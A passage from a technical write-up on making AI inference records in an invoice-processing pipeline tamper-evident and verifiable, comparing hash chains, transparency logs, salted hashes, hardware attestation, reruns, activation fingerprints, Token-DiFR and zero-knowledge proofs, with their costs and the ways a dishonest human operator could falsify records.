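The simplest repair is to put the commitment inside the token before signing the token. One signature then covers the contract, the model and the commitment. Hashing the token into the commitment would also work, but an engineer can't do both, because each would have to exist before the other. CRSA-1 could also adopt Fields's rule from MAI-1, under which a record is non-compliant if its inference number, nonce, signing key or time doesn't match the linked document.

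Even a correct link leaves some of the inference unrecorded. The input hash covers only what the engineer defines as the input. If the wrapper adds a prompt such as "report the total due" after hashing the invoice, someone can change the prompt without changing H(x). Tsyrulnikov warns that the hashed bytes may differ from those the model processed. The formula also omits the sampling temperature.

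### Records that are missing

Deleting the last records doesn't break the chain. If someone removes the third invoice's record, c₁ and c₂ still match, and neither shows that a third existed. The operator can also keep two versions of the history, one listing €4,180 to show the tax inspector and one listing €5,016 to show the supplier, and each is valid on its own. An inference that the wrapper never recorded leaves no trace, so the extractor's team could run the model ten times on a difficult invoice and record only the attempt that passed the acceptance check.

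Fields's audit log starts a new chain for each run of the pipeline, so someone can delete every entry for one invoice without breaking the chains for the others. The extractor's own chain of commitments would reveal the gap, but only if it continues from one invoice to the next.

Numbering the records helps only a little in detecting missing ones. Tsyrulnikov includes a sequence number in each receipt, but the numbering starts again whenever the software restarts, and compromised software can write any number. An unbroken sequence therefore doesn't prove that the set is complete, though a gap may indicate a missing receipt. Tsyrulnikov says that proving completeness requires an outside party to log or number the receipts.

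From level C2, Fields requires the operator to publish a Merkle root of the audit log to an append-only store, by default after every 1,000 events or every 60 seconds, whichever comes first. The office produces only a few events per minute, so the 60-second limit applies, and an employee has at most a minute to change a record before its root is public. But the rule doesn't specify who runs the store. If the office does, it may be able to rewrite the store too. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes a similar log for tool descriptions, makes its security claim conditional on somebody preserving and exporting the roots.

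Fields models public logging on Certificate Transparency. A web certificate links a cryptographic key to a website, and a false one lets an attacker impersonate the site. Companies that issue certificates therefore enter them in public logs. Each log signs its Merkle root and can prove that a certificate is present and that a newer root extends an older one without removing anything. Chrome has required this logging for new certificates since April 2018, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker.

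The same measures would help the invoice office in different ways:

- If someone deletes records after publication, the operator can't prove that the new root extends the old one.
- If the operator keeps two histories, the tax inspector and the supplier can compare the roots they received.
- If the payment component accepts only outputs whose commitments are under a published root, an unlogged output can't lead to a payment. The check may have to wait up to a minute for the next root.

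The payment rule still wouldn't expose the nine discarded attempts, because the extractor's team never sends them to the payment component. The public also can't search the office's log for suspicious entries, as website owners do with certificates, because invoices are private and the office publishes only roots. But each supplier could ask for proof that its own invoice is in the log.

In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a way to compare conversation histories privately. Their system records a person's conversations with a language model, and both the person and the provider sign a root that covers the whole account. The person's phone and laptop exchange these signed roots over encrypted channels. If the provider has shown the two devices conflicting histories, its signatures prove it.

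Conversations can also branch for honest reasons, such as when someone edits an old question and asks again. Xing and colleagues give each branch its own hash chain and gather the ends of the chains under the root of a tree. When someone deletes a conversation, a deletion record takes its place in the tree. The office would need similar branches if an accountant sent the report-writing agents back to an earlier draft, because a single chain would show the order of the inferences but not which draft each one continued from.

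Alternatively, someone outside the office could make the record. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it. If the office's bank did this for every payment draft, the office couldn't hide a draft by leaving it out of its own log. The bank would still have no record of invoices that the extractor read without producing a draft.

### Guessing what a hash hides

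Fields stores hashes so that the log doesn't contain sensitive data. This works for data that nobody can guess, such as a scan with its own pattern of specks and shadows, but not for the extractor's output, which can be guessed. Suppose a competitor obtains the audit log, which lists the output hash separately, and knows the supplier and where the total is printed. There are ten million possible amounts up to €100,000 in whole cents. At 5 microseconds per hash, the competitor can try all of them in 50 seconds and see which one matches.

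The office can prevent this by adding a salt r, a long random value that it keeps secret, and storing H(r ∥ y) instead of H(y). With a 128-bit salt, the competitor would have to guess the salt as well as the amount, which is infeasible. The nonce in Fields's formula doesn't prevent this guessing, because it isn't part of the input and output hashes, and anyone who has the token can read it.

Tsyrulnikov notes that a person who has only the original text can't recompute a salted hash, so the office needs a safe way to give salts to authorised auditors. It should use a new salt for each input and output, so that disclosing one salt doesn't expose the other records. If the office later has to delete an invoice for privacy reasons, it can delete the salts too. The chain stays intact, but nobody can use the remaining hashes to test guesses about what the invoice said.

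The office also has to keep whatever it may need to prove. Fields's retention rule requires operators to keep the event log for at least one year in general commercial use and seven in financial services, but it doesn't mention the inputs and outputs. Once the office deletes a scan, the scan's hash can no longer settle a dispute unless the supplier has an identical copy.

### What the records cost

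Fields allows 100 microseconds for each commitment: 20 to collect the measurements, 5 to compute the hash, 15 to assemble the token and 60 to sign it. These are requirements for future implementations, not measured times. One forward pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 to 70 milliseconds, so the limit would add 0.14% to 0.29%. But elsewhere in the same document, Fields claims an overhead of less than 0.1%.

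Both figures can be right, depending on what one record covers. A language model normally needs a forward pass for each token it writes. Ignoring the time it takes to read the input, the shares are:

| One record covers | Model's running time | Share taken by 100 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| one token | 35–70 ms | 0.14–0.29% |
| an extractor output of 25 tokens | 0.9–1.75 s | 0.006–0.011% |
| a report of 500 tokens | 17.5–35 s | 0.0003–0.0006% |

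The claim of less than 0.1% therefore holds for any response of at least three tokens if the wrapper makes one record per response. Recording once per response also makes sense for the office, because the payment component never receives a partial amount. But for a small model that runs in one millisecond, the same 100 microseconds would add 10%.

The limit also omits the time needed to hash the invoice, because its 5 microseconds for hashing cover only the final hash. At one gigabyte per second, a realistic speed for a modern processor, hashing a one-megabyte scan takes a millisecond. That is ten times the entire limit, but only about 0.1% of the time the extractor needs to write its output.

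Measured overheads are available for other systems, although these systems record different things from CRSA-1. *Notarized Agents* encrypts each receipt, signs it and adds it to a log. *CATP* (2026), which authorises agents' actions on a local computer, rechecks its audit chain before signing a receipt. Xing and colleagues implement their conversation records in a Python prototype.

| System | Time to make a record | Time to check it | Size |
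|---|---|---|---|
| *Notarized Agents* | 0.45 ms | 0.28 ms | 467 bytes |
| *CATP* | 183.6 ms | 174.4 ms | 977 bytes |
| Xing and colleagues | less than 1 ms to a few ms | similar | 0.9% on top of 21 KB of text |

The 0.45 milliseconds in *Notarized Agents* is 4.5 times Fields's limit, but only 0.03% to 0.05% of the extractor's running time. *CATP*'s 183.6 milliseconds would add 10% to 21% to that running time. The 183.6 milliseconds covers a complete command, including the new check of the chain. A wrapper could avoid that check by keeping the last commitment in memory.

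Signing probably takes longer than hashing. The log in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* handles over 130,000 entries per second, or less than 8 microseconds each, by building a Merkle tree and storing only its root in a trusted place. *Pirateship* (2026), a ledger that runs on several machines, signs at intervals and gives each client a proof that its transaction is in a batch. The office could save most of the 60 microseconds by signing in batches, but the payment component couldn't check a signature until the batch was signed.

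Fields allows 15 microseconds to verify a signature at each boundary. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records which person delegated a task to an agent, cites under 100 microseconds for a common type of signature and gives under 2 milliseconds for a chain of ten delegations. These are upper limits, so they don't show whether 15 microseconds is achievable.

The records take little storage unless the operator makes one for every token. Fields limits a signed token to 2,048 bytes, so two components that each process 10,000 invoices a month produce at most 41 MB of records. Recording each of the extractor's 25 output tokens per invoice would take up to 512 MB a month. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing system, has the provider commit to the scores from which the model chooses each token. Its estimate is about 1 KB of stored data per token, or 250 MB a month for the extractor. The provider can delete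 this data if nobody asks for an audit within a set time.

Protecting the signing key may add more overhead than making the record. From C2, Fields requires a key tied to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can sign statements about the code running in it. *OpenPcc* (2026) serves an 8-billion-parameter model from such an environment. It adds a single-digit percentage to the time for a forward pass, on top of the hardware's own slowdown. Proving the environment's identity takes a few milliseconds per request, even when many requests share one proof. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports added delay of just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Both systems also encrypt the conversation, so the overhead might be lower for an office that needed only signed records.

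## How can an outsider tell that the record is true?

The hashes in a record show that nobody has changed it since the operator committed to it, but the record may have been false from the start. Suppose the extractor's entropy averages 0.20 nats over 100 invoices, below the contract's floor of 0.25, and its operator records 0.30. The operator then hashes and signs this record, and an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds that they match.

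An outsider, such as the payment team or its auditor, has three questions:

- Did the named model produce this output from this input?
- Did the operator compute the measurements honestly?
- Does the contract describe the right property?

Outsiders can use hardware attestation, reruns or cryptographic proofs to find out which model produced an output. These methods cover the measurements only if an engineer includes them in the check. None of these methods can show that the contract describes the right property.

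Outsiders have good reason to check which model ran. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely. Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept a service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

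### Attestation by hardware

Remote attestation lets people check what software a distant computer is running. RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes three roles. In the invoice office, they could work like this:

- The attester is the machine that runs the extractor. Its hardware signs evidence about the machine, such as hashes of the firmware and the wrapper.
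- The verifier, perhaps an auditor, checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones.
- The relying party is the payment team. It gets the verifier's result and decides whether to accept the extractor's outputs.

RFC 9711 (2025) defines the Entity Attestation Token, a format for such evidence. The token is a signed set of named values, such as a nonce, a device identity and a software version. Fields uses this format for CRSA-1's signed token.

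To get from the hardware to a commitment, the verifier follows a chain:

1. The processor signs a report that contains a hash of the wrapper and a public key.
2. The wrapper signs the extractor's token with the matching private key.
3. The signature covers the commitment, provided that an engineer has added it to the token.
4. The commitment fixes the input, the output and the measurements.

The chain's reliability depends on how well the private key is protected. Fields allows the operator to generate the key inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), import it, or keep it outside and link it to the TEE with a certificate. An operator who holds the key outside can sign an entropy of 0.30 on any computer. An imported key has the same weakness if the operator kept a copy. Fields forbids external keys at the highest conformance level, C3, but accepts them at C2, so a buyer should ask for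 a key that has never been outside the TEE.

Large models run on GPUs, so the GPU has to attest as well. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported this since the H100. The GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and configuration, while the main processor signs one on the protected virtual machine that contains the wrapper. Neither report automatically identifies the model, so the software in the virtual machine has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the signed values. The runtime overhead seems low, judging by the earlier figures from Hazy Research.

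Attestation can expose the false entropy only if the wrapper calculates entropy inside the TEE. The operator then has to alter the wrapper to get 0.30, which changes the hash, and the verifier rejects the machine. This works only if someone independent has read the original code and approved its hash. If a program outside the TEE calculates the entropy and passes it to the wrapper, the wrapper will sign 0.30 and the verifier will not detect a problem.

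The same applies to any other data the wrapper takes from outside. If the operator adds a fake supplier to the register of payees, an unmodified wrapper will still confirm that supplier, so the signed values should include a hash of the register. Researchers have also published physical attacks on attestation hardware, so an operator with access to the machine may be able to forge a report.

### Running the model again

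An auditor who has the weights doesn't need to trust the operator's hardware. The auditor can run the model on the same 100 invoices, find an average entropy of about 0.20 nats and conclude that the recorded value of 0.30 is false. The auditor also needs the invoices and the prompt, and the operator of a proprietary model may refuse to hand over the weights.

Checking an output this way is harder because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B was run 1,000 times on one prompt and produced 80 different outputs, although the software always chose the token with the highest score.

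The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. But 0.004 + 0.004 is 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A GPU divides long sums among many small units. The order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together.

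*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how much batch size changes embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Individual numbers changed by up to about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. In a type of 8-bit arithmetic that sets its scale from the whole batch, they changed by up to 0.03.

An error of 10⁻⁴ is far too small to explain the difference between 0.20 and 0.30 nats, but it can change the extracted amount if the model's scores for "5,016" and "4,180" are almost equal. One changed token then affects every later token, as Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Training-Inference Kernel Contracts*. They add that a provider with several types of GPU in effect serves several slightly different models, and that spare capacity determines which one answers a request.

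Exact replay is still possible with the right records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs on the same setup matched bit for bit. The exceptions were some models with compressed integer weights, where certain GPU programs add numbers in whatever order they arrive. For all other models, an auditor can reproduce the calculation by knowing:

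- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the number format that the operator used;
- how the operator divided the model among several GPUs;
- the versions of the software;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes during operation, and logging it takes one whole number per step. Fields's list of token contents includes the hardware and the model but omits the batch size and the division among GPUs, so CRSA-1's records aren't enough for an exact replay.

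The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small model, its results matched the GPUs' results exactly in nearly all settings. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most frontier models are of this type.

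Operators can also prevent batch size from affecting the output by using GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of these programs, from Thinking Machines Lab. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the set it uses with its V4 models, so the slowdown may depend mainly on how much work engineers put into optimising the programs.

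Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample. If the operator falsifies a share p of the records and the auditor checks k of them, the auditor finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the year's 120,000 records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one record is false, the chance is less than 3%. Random checks therefore deter routine falsification more than a single lie. When a supplier disputes a particular payment, the auditor already knows which invoice to rerun.

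A customer can run a weaker check without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes model equality testing, in which the customer collects answers from the service and from the published weights, then tests whether the two sets have the same distribution. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of changes to the model with a median probability of 77.4%. The test requires published weights, and it can't verify an individual amount or a reported entropy.

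### Fingerprints of activations

A fingerprint lets an auditor compare the inside of two runs without storing all the intermediate values, or activations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a method that works as follows:

1. Every 32 tokens, the operator takes the activations of the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest. Rounding affects large values least.
2. The operator encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.
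3. The auditor runs the model over the input and the finished output together. The model can process all these tokens at once, which is much faster than writing them one by one.
4. The auditor compares the 128 values and accepts the run if the differences stay below set thresholds.

One threshold limits how many exponents can mismatch. The exponent is the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents out of 128, while runs with an altered prompt had at least 67. With the threshold at 38, Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and no misses. They compared hardware setups with 400 prompts on each of three models, which supports a false-alarm rate below about 0.25%. At 10,000 invoices a month, that could still mean up to about 25 false alarms.

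For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues expect light fine-tuning or small changes to the prompt to be harder to detect. They could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic only by a narrow margin.

Karvonen and colleagues improved on this with Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both parties know. It needs 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints for the same accuracy. After two tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish models with weights rounded to 4 bits from unaltered ones. Smaller changes, such as storing some intermediate values in 8 bits, took up to 20 tokens to detect.

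Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model generated the output. The operator could type "€4,180" by hand, run the genuine model over the invoice with this text attached, and record the activations. The auditor would run the model over the same text and find a match.

Token-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many systems choose the token t with the highest value of

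z(t) = ℓ(t) + T · g(t)

where ℓ is the model's score, T the sampling temperature and g random noise. If the operator and the auditor start from the same random seed, they get the same noise. The auditor can then calculate how far the operator's token falls short of the best one. Suppose each amount is a single token, and the auditor finds z = 9.2 for "5,016" and 4.1 for "4,180". If the operator reported 4,180, the shortfall is 5.1, far too large for a rounding error. A shortfall of 0.001 would be no cause for suspicion.

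The method adds no data to the operator's normal output, and in honest runs more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. It needed about 300 tokens, or 12 invoices at 25 tokens each, to detect 4-bit weights, and 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes. When the operator and the auditor used different GPUs, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models. Someone other than the operator should choose the seed, because an operator who chose it could try seeds until the model returned a convenient amount.

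These fingerprints don't contain the entropy, but the auditor's rerun also produces the model's probabilities, and the auditor can use them to calculate the true value of 0.20 nats. If the fingerprint matches, the operator can't use the excuse that its machine ran a different model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

An outsider without the weights can't rerun the model, but the operator can supply a cryptographic proof of the result. The proof is zero-knowledge if the outsider learns nothing from it about the weights or other secret data. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

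y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the output, W the weights, x the input and r a random seed that the operator didn't choose. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights in advance, so nobody can swap the model later. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the three main parts of such a proof:

- Commitments fix the weights and the intermediate values. The operator can later reveal chosen parts and prove that they match.
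- A method called sumcheck covers the matrix multiplications, which consist of very long sums. The outsider sends random challenges, and a false sum almost certainly leads to an inconsistent answer. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.
- Lookups cover functions that are hard to express as sums and products. The operator proves that every pair of input and output it used appears in a fixed table.

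The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days to prove. This assumes a separate proof for each token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, and Xia and colleagues list a result that the company Attestable published on its blog without peer review. The results come from different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the speeds are only roughly comparable:

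| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | under 200 kB | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | Solberg |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens per second | about 18.8 MB | Solberg |

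Llama 4 Maverick uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so its proofs take less computation than its size suggests. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a stretch of up to 1,024 tokens. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, as well as the random sampling and the point where the model stopped.

Checking a Sable proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, depending on the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 2.36 seconds for zkLLM with a 7-billion-parameter model.

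Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and the office would produce that many in two months. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public.

If each invoice and its prompt total 4,096 tokens, a proof would cost 6.4 cents by Solberg's figures. The office would pay $640 a month for proofs that take one GPU 257 hours and fill 1.4 terabytes. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, which supports the conclusion in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that such systems can't yet replace ordinary high-volume serving. Still, six cents seems affordable for payments of several thousand euros. Qwen2.5-32B reads only text, so another program would have to transcribe the scan first, and the proof wouldn't cover the transcription.

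The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the original. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B to integer arithmetic. The converted model's top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. An office that wants proofs has to use the converted model for its invoices and measure that model's error rate again.

Operators can reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random sample of a model's layers, and its largest test was a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals a sample of activations instead, which an outsider can check in 12 milliseconds.

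Checking only a sample of the layers gives less certainty. If the operator tampers with one of 80 layers and the auditor checks eight at random, the auditor misses the tampering 90% of the time. *NanoZK* (2026) also considers an operator who knows in advance which layers the auditor will check and alters only the others. The operator should therefore commit to all the layers before anyone chooses the sample.

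A proof like Sable's wouldn't expose the false entropy, because the proven claim covers the tokens and not the measurements. The operator could attach a valid proof to a record that contains 0.30. An engineer could add the entropy formula to the claim, since it depends on probabilities that the proof already covers. Each field would first need an exact definition of its measurement, which MAI-1 omits by design.

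To check what a chip's temperature was last March, an outsider has to rely on a sensor reading that the attested hardware signed at the time, because no proof or rerun can recover the temperature.

### Choosing a method

The costs and model sizes below come from the tests described so far, and the attestation figures include those from Hazy Research and *OpenPcc*.

| Method | What it establishes | What the outsider must trust | Cost | Largest demonstrated model |
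|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | approved software ran on genuine hardware | the chip maker, the machine's physical security, whoever approved the software | under 1% to a few per cent of running time, plus any slowdown of the hardware itself | 32 billion parameters |
| Exact rerun | this model gives this output for this input | the outsider's copy of the weights, the operator's log of settings | one rerun per check, and up to about 20% of throughput if the operator fixes the order of addition | GLM-4.6 on identical hardware, Qwen3-4B by imitation |
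| Activation fingerprint | this model processed this text | the copy of the weights, the thresholds | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token, and one fast rerun per check | 70 billion parameters |
| Token-DiFR | this model chose these tokens | the copy of the weights, the thresholds, a fairly chosen seed | nothing extra for the operator, and one fast rerun per check | 30 billion parameters |
| Cryptographic proof | the committed model produced this output | the cryptography, the proof software, the published commitment to the weights | 41 to 50 times the running time for Sable | 32 billion parameters, or 400.7 billion for a mixture-of-experts model |

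If the extractor uses a model with public weights, the office should probably choose Token-DiFR. An auditor can rerun every disputed invoice and a monthly random sample, and recalculate the entropy at the same time. The operator has to keep the invoices and the seeds.

If the weights are secret, attestation adds the least overhead, as long as the wrapper calculates the measurements inside the TEE and an independent person approves the wrapper's code. An office that doesn't trust the chip maker can demand zero-knowledge proofs for its largest payments. It could also combine attestation with occasional reruns by an auditor the operator trusts with the weights. To get away with a false record, the operator would then have to defeat the hardware and hope the auditor doesn't rerun that invoice.

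### True records of wrong outputs

An output can pass all these checks and still be wrong. For example, the extractor wrongly returned the invoice's subtotal of €4,180. A rerun gives €4,180 again. An attestation report shows that the approved wrapper and model were running, and a cryptographic proof shows that the committed weights produce €4,180. The entropy may be above its floor and honestly reported. Fields acknowledges that attestation provides evidence of a system's configuration but does not guarantee its behaviour.

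The office can add a better property to the contract, such as the check for a tax line and a larger total, and then use any of these methods to show that the check ran. But somebody has to think of that property first, and even a proof that the extractor read an invoice correctly wouldn't show whether the invoice was forged.
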